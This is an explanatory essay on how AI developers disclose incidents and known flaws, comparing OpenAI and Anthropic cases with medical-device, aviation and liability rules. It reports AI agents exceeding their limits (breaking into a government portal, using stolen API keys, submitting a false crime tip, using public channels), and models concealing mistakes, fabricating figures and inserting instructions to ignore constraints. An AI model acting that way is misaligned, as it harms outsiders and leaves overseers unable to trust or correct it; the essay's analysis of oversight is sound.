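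OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past activity after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September it emailed a Services Australia inbox for security reports from the public. Staff found the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the way OpenAI had notified the government "unacceptable" and said the company had taken far too long. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts". On the government's side, staff checked the inbox only once a day and it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

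The third incident involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had sold to the public since October 2025. On the night of 18 July, the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it filled in a form claiming to have seen someone near the scene who matched the description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

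Anthropic discovered on 28 September that Claude had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia crime website, and it told the police on 7 October. The police found the tip in the website's spam, so no homicide detective had seen it. Anthropic also disclosed that a model had submitted forms to an unnamed government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. The company says it notified every government agency involved in its cases (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, 2026).

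| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident** | 11–13 July | 18 June | 18 July |
| **Developer found out** | 20 July | By 12 August | 28 September |
| **Affected party found out** | By 16 July, before OpenAI | Email sent 10 September, found 11 September | 7 October |
| **Model on public release?** | Agents under test; unclear whether the same models were also on sale | No | Yes, though the incident happened in a test |

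Anthropic took 72 of the 81 days in the Philadelphia case to notice what had happened. In the Medicare case, up to 55 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach. A rule requiring developers to tell affected outsiders promptly would have shortened only the remaining time, nine days for Anthropic and at least 29 for OpenAI. To shorten the earlier delays, developers have to monitor their tests better.

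Those 29 days mattered because OpenAI could stop its agent, but only Services Australia could repair the flaw in its own server. In Philadelphia, Anthropic could end the test itself, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that it did. The police mainly needed to know the tip was false so that nobody would act on it. Without the spam filter, a detective might have wasted days on it or questioned an innocent person.

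On the published evidence, OpenAI didn't intend the Medicare breach, so the gap that led to it was inadvertent. But once staff had recorded it, OpenAI chose to wait before telling Services Australia. Waiting is hard to call prudent, because the agency confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline less than six days after the email arrived.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

Until September 2026, OpenAI had no systematic way to decide which incidents to publish. It often waited until it could report several together, or added them to a new model's system card. Early that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials had known and chosen not to disclose it. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI replied that the hijacking was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

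The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki incident doesn't fit cleanly into either category. The wiki's owner might still have wanted OpenAI to tell them about the incident.

OpenAI published its new rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. They cover behaviour that is inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. This broad definition includes a model that hides a mistake from its user as well as one that breaks into a server. Any employee can flag an incident. Safety and alignment staff then establish what happened and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system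 to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes three tracks.

| Track | Incidents | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| **Ready for disclosure** | Those that need little further investigation | Six business days |
| **Minor investigation** | Those that need more technical review | 12 business days |
| **Large investigation, or "slow track"** | Complex cases, particularly those involving third parties | No fixed date, but an initial notice as soon as possible |

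The tracks sort incidents by how much investigation they need, not by severity, so a serious incident could be published quickly if it was easy to understand. But OpenAI expects complex cases that affect outsiders to go on the slow track, and it said the Hugging Face breach would have gone there, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Those who need information most urgently may therefore depend on the only track without a deadline.

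OpenAI released its first six incident reports on the same day, and ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes them. Two concern the summaries that models write to help them continue a long task. In one, an unreleased model inserted instructions to disregard its normal constraints, and OpenAI found 27 instances of this kind of editing. In the other, GPT-5.6 Sol altered its summaries during training to cover up mistakes.

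In the third case, a user asked a model for earnings figures, and it searched for exposed API keys, which work like passwords for programs, and used them without authorisation. When that failed, it made the figures up. A fourth model worked out the sizes of some lakes, then uploaded its own file to the internet so it could cite a source. In the other two cases, agents used a software repository as a message board and shared files through a public website, although their task allowed only local files.

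OpenAI said these reports did not cover all its known cases or show how often such behaviour occurs. The file the fourth model uploaded dates from October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, so the public learned of it about 11 months later. The third case probably also affected an outsider, because the owner of those keys would have needed to replace them.

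The framework, as news organisations describe it, doesn't include a separate duty to notify affected parties by a set deadline. Gulf News reports that the slow track may include telling third parties. OpenAI's targets are for telling the public, so a company could meet them by publishing a report that the affected party never sees.

The Medicare breach was not among the first six reports, although OpenAI had known about it for at least a month. Tom's Hardware suggests that it was on the slow track. Waiting to publish was defensible, because Services Australia had taken the portal offline only the evening before. That doesn't justify waiting four weeks to tell the agency privately.

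OpenAI has since accepted this. On 6 October Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said it would now notify affected parties immediately and give them regular updates. This promise is closer to a separate duty, but "immediately" could mean when staff first suspect a breach or when they confirm it, which might have been weeks apart in the Medicare case.

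OpenAI also decides which incidents its framework covers, and has admitted some, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, only after outsiders reported them. It hopes to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. Such criteria would be useful beyond OpenAI, since Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, have also reported similar incidents months late.

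### Flaws that outsiders find

Sometimes the outsider discovers the flaw and has to tell the developer. Software security has an established procedure for this, called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately, gives the developer time to fix it (often 90 days) and then publishes. The secrecy protects users until the fix is ready, and the deadline keeps the developer from delaying indefinitely. Google took 53 days to patch the Antigravity flaw that Pillar Security reported in January.

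OpenAI also has a policy, the *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, for flaws it finds in other people's software. Under this policy, disclosure can be justified when, for example, the vendor gives permission, there is credible evidence that attackers are already exploiting the flaw, or the vendor doesn't respond. The hole in the Medicare portal was also in someone else's system, although an agent found it by breaking in.

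OpenAI treats security flaws and behavioural flaws in its own products differently. Its policy for cataloguing software vulnerabilities covers technical flaws, and the company aims to acknowledge reports of these within three business days. The policy excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's rules), hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour, which OpenAI asks people to report elsewhere. This exclusion makes sense for a catalogue of software bugs, but the flattery in GPT-4o and Grok's sexualised images were both behavioural problems, so even a good procedure that covered only security bugs would have missed them.

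In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader procedure for general-purpose AI (systems that people can use for many different tasks) in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They recommend agreed rules for how researchers should test systems, and a standard form for reporting flaws that would make the flaws easier for developers to reproduce and prioritise. They want developers to accept reports about a wide range of flaws and to give researchers legal protection. They also want shared infrastructure for passing a report to everyone the flaw may affect.

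The proposal keeps the private report but changes who receives it. In ordinary software, a finder can usually report a flaw to one maker, although coordinating bodies exist for flaws in components that many products share. An AI flaw may affect the company that trained the model, the businesses that built products on it, and competitors whose models behave the same way. A finder working alone would struggle to identify all of them.

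### Why repair deadlines suit behaviour badly

A repair deadline works well when an engineer can change some code and confirm that the attack has stopped working. Retraining a model usually only makes the bad behaviour less frequent. Suppose a researcher reports a prompt that defeats a safeguard 30% of the time, and after 90 days of work it succeeds 1% of the time. If attempts are independent, someone who tries the prompt ten times has about a 90% chance of never getting past the safeguard and may conclude that the flaw is gone, even though an attacker can keep trying until the prompt works.

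The flaw can also come back in a later model, as happened with flaws involving invisible text in Google's models and tasks on a computer screen in Anthropic's. A deadline for the first model would have little bearing on the next, and a developer could claim to have met the deadline by retiring the old model.

Other companies' models may have the same flaw, because developers use similar data and training methods. If a researcher warns one company and publishes after 90 days, attackers can try the published attack on the models of competitors that had no warning. The researcher could warn them all, but a leak would be more likely because more people would know about the flaw.

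Abandoning deadlines would let developers leave flaws open indefinitely. A better rule would set a deadline for reporting on a flaw, even if the developer can't promise a repair. After 90 days, for example, the developer might have to publish how often the flaw still occurs, what it has restricted in the meantime and when it will test again. This puts less pressure on the developer than a repair deadline, but the developer can meet it even when nobody knows how to fix the flaw.

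### Early notice and the risk of helping attackers

Developers have a good reason to delay publishing an unfixed flaw, because attackers can read the announcement too. This is a much weaker reason to delay a private warning. In a hypothetical example, an attacker has a 2% chance each week of exploiting an unannounced flaw and a 10% chance if the developer makes it public. If the affected system's owner needs one week to fix the flaw after hearing about it, the chance of an attack during that week is 2% after a private warning and 10% after a public announcement.

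If the developer warns the owner privately at once, the chance of an attack is 2%. If it publishes at once, the chance is 10%. If it investigates for four weeks before warning the owner privately, the hole stays open for five weeks and the chance is about 9.6%, so in this example the delay is almost as dangerous as immediate publication.

Early private warnings can be false alarms. OpenAI's review of past activity covered billions of runs, so even a very low rate of false alarms could waste a lot of other organisations' time. But the recipient has the server's records, so it can sometimes check a warning faster than the developer can. The developer could say plainly that it suspects a breach, describe what it knows and promise more details.

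The affected party may prefer to keep the matter private for a while. In September, Services Australia's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. An agency has a good reason to want time for repairs, but it may also want to avoid embarrassment. A developer could reasonably agree to wait a fixed number of days without giving the agency a permanent veto.

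A developer can't privately warn people it can't identify. Anthropic could contact the Philadelphia police, but nobody has a list of everyone whose tax documents an accountant's AI agent might leak. The developer then has to warn the public, though it can often leave out the exact attack. Once attackers are already using the method, keeping it secret protects far fewer people.

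## How medical devices and aircraft enter service with known defects

David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, resigned in October 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's culture was broken. He argued that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, which it calls iterative deployment. It releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his main objection, that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures are getting bigger as systems become more capable.

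Robinson said in an NPR interview that the approach had worked well for chatbots, but that agents acting in the world need much more redundancy (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). At an airport, a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a disaster, because other safeguards allow for the mistake. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making planes fly safely or running nuclear reactors. He argued that AI companies don't know how to build such protections, "but other people do" (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

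OpenAI replied that it ensures its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. It had just shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which gives the second claim some support. Constantin reports that OpenAI also promised tighter security in its testing systems and more work with outside testers. None of this answers Robinson's point about expertise, which Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until he resigned that summer, called "substantial and correct".

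### What a release can teach

*On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's reasons for iterative deployment. OpenAI once expected advanced AI to arrive in a single leap, and it withheld an early model, GPT-2, out of caution. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt.

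In July 2026 OpenAI offered some evidence for this view in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. Staff using a model trained for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. This is a good argument for trying a model in practical work before trusting it, but a weaker one for releasing it to the public, because the lessons came from limited internal use.

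Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for advanced AI until October 2024, now regrets helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He accepts that developers should learn from experience when there is no other way. He objects to releasing products with "already-known flaws" when this speeds up shipping but not learning. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" told him not to regret it, because iterative deployment had been "a massive success". Roon wrote that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, developers will have learned that through iterative deployment.

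Brundage replied that people use the term to mean many things. He has no regrets if it means getting some real-world experience, but he thinks it also gave companies a licence to be sloppy. The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear. A developer could satisfy both by writing down, before a release, what it expects to learn and how many users it needs to learn it.

Developers can often find a failure with a small release. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a developer needs about 30,000 conversations. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, so one conversation each from 0.006% of them would have been enough, provided someone was checking for the failure. xAI could likewise have learned that people would ask Grok to undress strangers without millions of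 images. Developers do need a large release to find much rarer failures and some attacks that only a determined outsider would think of.

Aviation and medicine, the fields with the expertise Robinson wants, also put products into service with known defects, and both have written rules for doing so.

### Unfixed bugs in medical software

A company selling a medical device that contains software in the United States usually has to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a list of the known problems it hasn't fixed before the device goes on sale. The FDA calls these unresolved anomalies, and its main guidance on them is *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023).

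The FDA's broad definition of an anomaly includes any departure from behaviour expected on the basis of requirements, design documents, standards or "someone's perceptions or experiences". Giese (2025) explains in *Unresolved Anomalies* that a user's complaint can therefore count even if the software does exactly what its designers intended. Giese, a partner at Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions, gives sample entries, including one for a program that doctors use to view medical scans.

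| What the entry must contain | Giese's example |
|---|---|
| **Description** | Scans loaded from a remote archive sometimes appear with light and dark reversed. |
| **How the company found it** | Testing against the design |
| **Effect on safety** | Moderate. Users can see the problem immediately, but someone who missed it could misread the scan. |
| **Effect on cybersecurity** | None |
| **Correction plan, and reason for not fixing it yet** | The next version will fix it. It affects 0.1% of images, and users can reload the image. |

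A hospital that opens 20,000 images a week would see about 20 reversed ones, so the case for waiting depends on doctors noticing them. The company could test this by adding reversed scans to a practice session without warning. The FDA also warns manufacturers against unrealistically low estimates of how often software will fail. If they can't estimate the probability properly, they should assume the failure will happen and focus on how it could harm a patient.

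Telling users to reload the image is also the weakest kind of remedy, because the FDA ranks information for users last among remedies, as do the safety standards behind Ziosi and colleagues' ranking. The program could instead compare each image with the settings stored in the file and block any that didn't match.

Companies can also rank their anomalies by risk and classify them using SW91, an American standard that groups health software defects by the kind of mistake that caused them, such as a bad requirement or a coding error. Giese lists both steps as suggestions, not requirements. He also makes a simpler distinction between software that was built incorrectly and software that works as designed but was the wrong thing to build. The FDA's final guidance also asks for more detail about how a company discovered each anomaly and what caused it, according to BioWorld's *FDA's final guidance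 for device software functions tightens requirements for anomalies*.

The list is part of a larger file in which the manufacturer explains how it judges risk. The FDA recommends that the manufacturer write down what risk it will accept before it first evaluates the software's risks. If a risk doesn't meet that standard and can't be reduced further, the manufacturer should show that the device's benefits outweigh it. Setting the standard first is stricter than deciding what is acceptable after seeing the results, though the manufacturer still proposes its own standard.

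Accounts differ on how much manufacturers have to tell users. Giese says the instructions should include any anomalies that users can work around, while RegDesk, another consultancy, says users should get the complete list. Giese also warns that if a complicated device has no unresolved anomalies, the FDA may suspect that its makers didn't look hard enough, which gives companies a reason to disclose some defects.

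### Flying with broken equipment

US aviation rules normally require everything installed on an aircraft to work when it takes off. According to NATA (2024), a US trade association for aviation businesses, an airline can get an exemption through a minimum equipment list, which names the items that may be out of order and any procedures the crew must then follow. The manufacturer first writes a master list for the aircraft type, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves it. Each airline then uses the master list to write its own, which also needs approval and can be stricter than the master list but not looser.

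The simplified entry below, for a twin-engined jet, covers the two air-conditioning packs, which also supply the air that pressurises the cabin.

| Part of the entry | Air-conditioning packs |
|---|---|
| **Number installed** | 2 |
| **Number that must work** | 1 |
| **Condition** | The aircraft must fly no higher than 25,000 feet. |
| **Repair deadline** | Category C, ten days |

The height limit follows from one of the FAA's main criteria. According to Hessburg (2001), in *Minimum Equipment Lists (MEL) Part 2*, the aircraft must remain acceptably safe even if the next critical component in the same system also fails. If the second pack stops, the crew has to descend to about 10,000 feet, where people can breathe normally without a pressurised cabin. That is a descent of 15,000 feet from 25,000 feet, compared with 27,000 feet from a typical cruising height of 37,000 feet.

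The FAA sets repair deadlines for faults that an aircraft may fly with, and sorts them into four categories. Airlines have three days to repair a category B fault, ten for C and 120 for D, while each category A item has its own deadline. The count starts the day after someone records the fault. If an airline records a failed air-conditioning pack, a category C fault, on Monday 5 October, it must repair the pack by the end of Thursday 15 October or stop flying the aircraft, unless it has authority to extend the deadline. The captain can also refuse to fly the aircraft before the deadline.

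Passengers rarely know which equipment is out of order on their flight, but anyone can look up which equipment the FAA allows to be out of order. Boeing must give the public unrestricted access to the FAA's *Master Minimum Equipment List* (2026) for the 737. The FAA also publishes comments on proposed changes, with its responses. Its *Final Comment Log* (2026) includes requests as minor as adding the word "Letter" to a page header, which the FAA accepted.

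### The alert that didn't work on most 737 MAXs

The 737 MAX has two sensors that measure its angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If the readings differ by more than ten degrees for more than ten seconds, the pilots are supposed to see an "AOA DISAGREE" alert. Boeing meant every MAX to have this alert, but it didn't work on most of them.

Boeing said in a public statement in May 2019 that its engineers had discovered a defect in the 737 MAX's display software in 2017, several months after deliveries began. The software had tied the angle-of-attack disagree alert to a separate angle-of-attack indicator, which was an optional extra, so the alert worked only for airlines that had bought the indicator.

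Boeing experts reviewed the defect, decided that the missing alert did not harm the aircraft's safety or operation, and left the repair for the next planned update of the display software. Members of Congress who investigated later said that Boeing had scheduled this for 2020, about three years after the discovery. Boeing kept delivering aircraft without a working alert and did not tell the FAA or the airlines.

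On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing told the FAA about the defect in November. In a bulletin to airlines on 6 November, it mentioned that the alert appeared only on aircraft with the optional indicator. In December a Boeing safety board reviewed the defect again and reached the same conclusion. The following March an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. In May, Dan Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told Congress he was unhappy that Boeing had taken 13 months to report the defect to the agency after discovering it.

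Boeing had some grounds for its classification. The FAA also rated the missing alert as low risk after learning of it. The alert only gives pilots information, and both crashes involved a different and much more dangerous problem, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash. One of the aircraft's sensors was wrong by about 21 degrees, more than enough to trigger the alert. The pilots on the previous flight had trouble but saw no alert to report, so the mechanics lacked a clue that would have pointed them to the faulty sensor. A review that covered only what pilots need in an emergency would have missed the alert's use in maintenance.

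In the quadrant's terms, the defect was inadvertent when Boeing delivered the first aircraft and became deliberate when its experts decided to leave it in place. Waiting for a scheduled update might have been prudent if Boeing had told its customers. An airline could then have ordered the indicator, which would have made the alert work, or given its mechanics another way to check the sensors. AI developers usually keep a flaw quiet because attackers could exploit the information, but Boeing had little reason to worry about that.

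The minimum equipment list did not catch the defect because it covers equipment that breaks, and a mechanic had no reason to report an alert as broken when it had never appeared. Boeing therefore decided what to do through its own internal process, much as an AI developer does with a known gap. It gave itself about three years to fix the defect, while an airline has ten days to replace an air-conditioning pack.

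### Can AI developers use these rules?

Both systems depend on people knowing what the product is supposed to do. That is fairly clear for a pressurisation system, but nobody can write down every correct answer for a chatbot. However, the specification doesn't have to cover everything. In another of Giese's examples, software that analyses heart rhythms sometimes mistakes one type of abnormal beat for a normal one. The company lists the error and notes that the software still exceeds the minimum accuracy required by the relevant standard. An AI developer could similarly state the highest failure rate it will accept for a single safety claim, as the debt card requires.

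The broad definition of an anomaly would also have been useful at OpenAI in April 2025. Testers' vague unease about GPT-4o would have been enough to record an anomaly, and someone would have had to explain in writing why the company was releasing the model anyway.

An AI developer that copied the FDA's list exactly would leave out some serious risks, though. Giese says companies don't usually include a risk that remains when appropriate measures are in place and working as expected, because it is a limitation of the design. Prompt injection arguably fits that description, and it is one of the gaps customers most need to know about. An AI developer's list should therefore include such limitations as well as bugs.

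Repair deadlines are harder to apply to AI, since nobody can promise to eliminate prompt injection by a set date, but a deadline can still limit how long a permission lasts. For example, if a browser agent may use logged-in accounts until 31 March, the developer could switch that feature off on 1 April unless a named person had reviewed new test results and approved it again. The FDA's procedure for risks that nobody can reduce further would also work for AI, since it requires an argument about the benefits of the particular product. Anthropic's broader argument, that it does good by remaining a leading developer, would not meet that requirement.

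The FAA's rule about the next failure may be the most useful one to borrow. A developer applying it to an AI agent would assume that the model has already misbehaved and ask whether the remaining safeguards could prevent serious harm. For Astra, the answer would depend on the task, because OpenAI's monitors were much better at catching sabotage than deliberate underperformance.

Engineers can often make an aircraft's backup physically separate from the part it protects, but AI safeguards may share a weakness. Suppose 1% of attacks fool a model, and a second model that checks its actions misses 1% of the bad ones. If these failures are independent, one attack in 10,000 gets through. If the two models were trained similarly and the checker misses half of the attacks that fool the first, one in 200 gets through. A developer would have to measure how often both models fail on the same attack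 before relying on the backup.

AI developers, including OpenAI, also mostly lack an outside authority that can refuse a release. A developer need not wait for a regulator to set its limits in advance, publish its known gaps and let permissions expire. But without a regulator, outsiders would find it harder to trust the developer's ratings of how serious each gap is, and nobody could stop it from relaxing a limit that became inconvenient. Robinson suggested to WBOI that government could help by making redundancy an expectation.

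A regulator alone wouldn't solve this, since Boeing had one and didn't tell it about the defective alert for more than a year. Companies should therefore have to report a defect when they discover it, whether or not they consider it serious. If Boeing had told the FAA and the airlines in 2017, its experts might still have reached the same conclusion, but mechanics or airline engineers could have pointed out what those experts had overlooked.

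Aviation's system of master lists and airlines' own lists could work for AI even without a regulator. A developer would publish a master list of each model's known gaps and the conditions under which it considered the model acceptable. Businesses that build on the model would write stricter lists for their own products. A counselling service would need strict rules for conversations about self-harm, while a company that uses the same model to sort invoices might only need to stop it from making payments. Large customers could demand such a list before signing a contract.

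None of these rules can establish whether a very capable model would behave well when nobody is watching. Robinson calls this a scientific problem nobody knows how to solve, and he wants new research on it before companies build much more capable systems. Mowshowitz agrees about the research, but he thinks AI companies needed Robinson's proposals for everyday safety six months ago, and that these proposals won't be enough for what the companies may build in the next six months.

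## When the law treats a known gap as a fault

Aviation authorities can ground an aircraft with a known defect. AI developers mostly face legal scrutiny later, when a court decides what the company knew and how carefully it acted. The quadrant classifies shortcuts by the same two facts, but lawyers define the categories differently, and a company is sometimes liable regardless of what it knew.

### Negligence, recklessness and knowledge

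A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, whether or not anyone there noticed the danger. The Model Penal Code, an American template for criminal statutes, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Civil courts use similar tests when they decide whether to add punitive damages to compensation. Knowledge means being aware of a fact, or practically certain that a result will follow, so a developer can know about a gap without knowing, in the legal sense, that anyone will get hurt.

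Reasonable care can mean more care than anyone else in the industry takes. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe a 1932 case in which an American court faulted a tugboat for having no working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one. The radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. Learned Hand, the judge in that case, later turned the idea into a formula. A party is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is smaller than the probability of the harm (P) times its size (L):

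**B < P × L**

Under this formula, the hypothetical developer that left $10 million of expected harm in place to avoid a $3 million delay would be negligent, because the formula counts everyone's losses, not only the developer's. In real cases, courts rarely have such clear figures for expected harm and the cost of preventing it.

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already carry some legal weight because a court can use them to decide what counts as reasonable care. In its voluntary AI risk framework, for example, the US government suggests having a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues conclude that many AI companies probably fall short of their duty of care. They may be right, but an injured person would still have to prove that the lack of a plan to halt the system led to the injury.

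The four versions of the Amharic chatbot show how the law's grades line up with the quadrant.

| Version | Place in the quadrant | Likely grade of fault |
|---|---|---|
| **The manager reads the note and launches without limits** | Deliberate, reckless | Recklessness, if she understood the danger |
| **She caps the service, warns users and sets a deadline for tests** | Deliberate, prudent | Possibly none, if her precautions were reasonable |
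| **Nobody checks which languages the company has tested** | Inadvertent, reckless | Negligence |
| **A contractor mislabels the tests and a sensible review misses it** | Inadvertent, prudent | Probably none |

Fowler would call the company in the third row reckless, but a court probably wouldn't, because nobody at the company was aware of the risk.

The map does not hold at all under strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. All four versions of the chatbot give the same dangerous dose, so an injured user might win a lawsuit over any of them. American courts are still deciding when a chatbot counts as a product, which is one of the questions in the GPT-4o lawsuits.

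### What the new laws require

Most of the new laws on AI and software set specific duties rather than rely on a general standard of care. They treat known gaps in quite different ways.

| Law | When it applies | Treatment of a known gap |
|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | Since January 2026 | Requires some disclosure and holds developers to their own promises |
| **EU code of practice for general-purpose AI** | Supports legal duties in force since August 2025 | Requires disclosure to the regulator and holds developers to their own limits |
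| **EU Cyber Resilience Act** | Reporting since September 2026, most other duties from December 2027 | Bans the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities |
| **EU Product Liability Directive** | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Doesn't ban the gap, but makes the manufacturer pay for certain harms |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | From January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 |

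California was the first US state to pass a law specifically on frontier AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The law also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether they follow their framework. Smaller frontier developers face a narrower version of that ban, according to ZwillGen, a law firm.

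SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) also excludes risks from information already publicly available in much the same form. The law would not normally cover a chatbot's advice to take a dangerous dose, a flattering answer to someone in crisis or a sexualised photo of a stranger.

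Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. An incident can qualify if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal injured nobody and may not have met any of the definitions. If it had, OpenAI would have had to report the incident to California, but still not to Services Australia.

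The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can show compliance by following a code of practice. A company that signs the code's safety chapter sets criteria for which systemic risks it will accept. It should go ahead with a model only if the risks meet those criteria, and it explains its decision in a model report to the EU's AI Office. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a draft based mainly on that chapter, also has sections on who is responsible for each risk, outside assessors, and updates to the model report. The code is stricter than SB 53 because a signatory has to hold back a model whose risks don't meet the criteria. But the company proposes those criteria itself, and the public may see only a summary of the report.

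### A ban on known vulnerabilities

The Cyber Resilience Act is the only one of these laws that comes close to banning known gaps outright. Manufacturers must assess the cybersecurity risks of software and connected devices and, based on that assessment, sell them in the EU "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". This rule applies from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, sending a first warning within 24 hours.

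The Act lists browsers among the products that need extra scrutiny, so it should cover an AI browser that people install. The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operating conditions. Researchers have repeatedly hijacked AI browsers with prompt injection, so on a plain reading these products have a known exploitable vulnerability that nobody can completely remove.

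Regulators could in theory keep every such browser off the European market. They could also decide that a manufacturer complies if it limits what a hijacked agent can do, because the rule depends on a risk assessment. That reading is more practical and would encourage the right precautions, such as keeping the agent out of the user's accounts by default. A developer that relied on a warning would have a weaker case for compliance.

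The Act is about security, so it doesn't cover behaviour such as flattery. It also doesn't cover many services that people use only through a website.

### Paying for harm without fault

The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property or data, even if they never bought or used the product. This gives a remedy to some third parties whom a warning inside the product wouldn't help. Humiliation alone doesn't qualify, so many of the people whom Grok undressed in images would have to claim under a different law.

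A manufacturer can escape liability if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge meant that nobody could have discovered the defect while the product was under its control. Member states may restrict this defence. Because the test is what anyone could have discovered, a company's own ignorance doesn't count. The company with the mislabelled Amharic tests acted sensibly, but anyone who tested the chatbot in Amharic could have found the problem, so the defence would probably fail.

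The defence also covers only defects that nobody could have discovered. Prompt injection is well known, so a developer can't rely on the defence merely because nobody can fix the problem. The developer could still argue that its product isn't defective, since a product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Clear limits and instructions might support that argument.

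New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's audit law adds an outside check on developers, whereas California and New York largely leave checking to the companies themselves.

### Did OpenAI break its own rules?

A month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Nolan,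 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

The dispute is about two columns of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For a model with High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column includes protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The risk column next to it includes the danger that a model could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

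OpenAI says it meant the second column to limit the first, so a model needs the extra safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. It also disclosed that its monitoring of internal use worked only after the fact and would not have been adequate for the report the framework calls for. If the safeguards were mandatory, OpenAI had more or less documented that it lacked them.

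The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support, because elsewhere it requires a report on misalignment safeguards for a model that has long-range autonomy and is rated High in any tracked area. That rule would add little for cybersecurity if a High rating there alone triggered the safeguards. Even before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had concluded only that High cyber capability "probably" triggers them.

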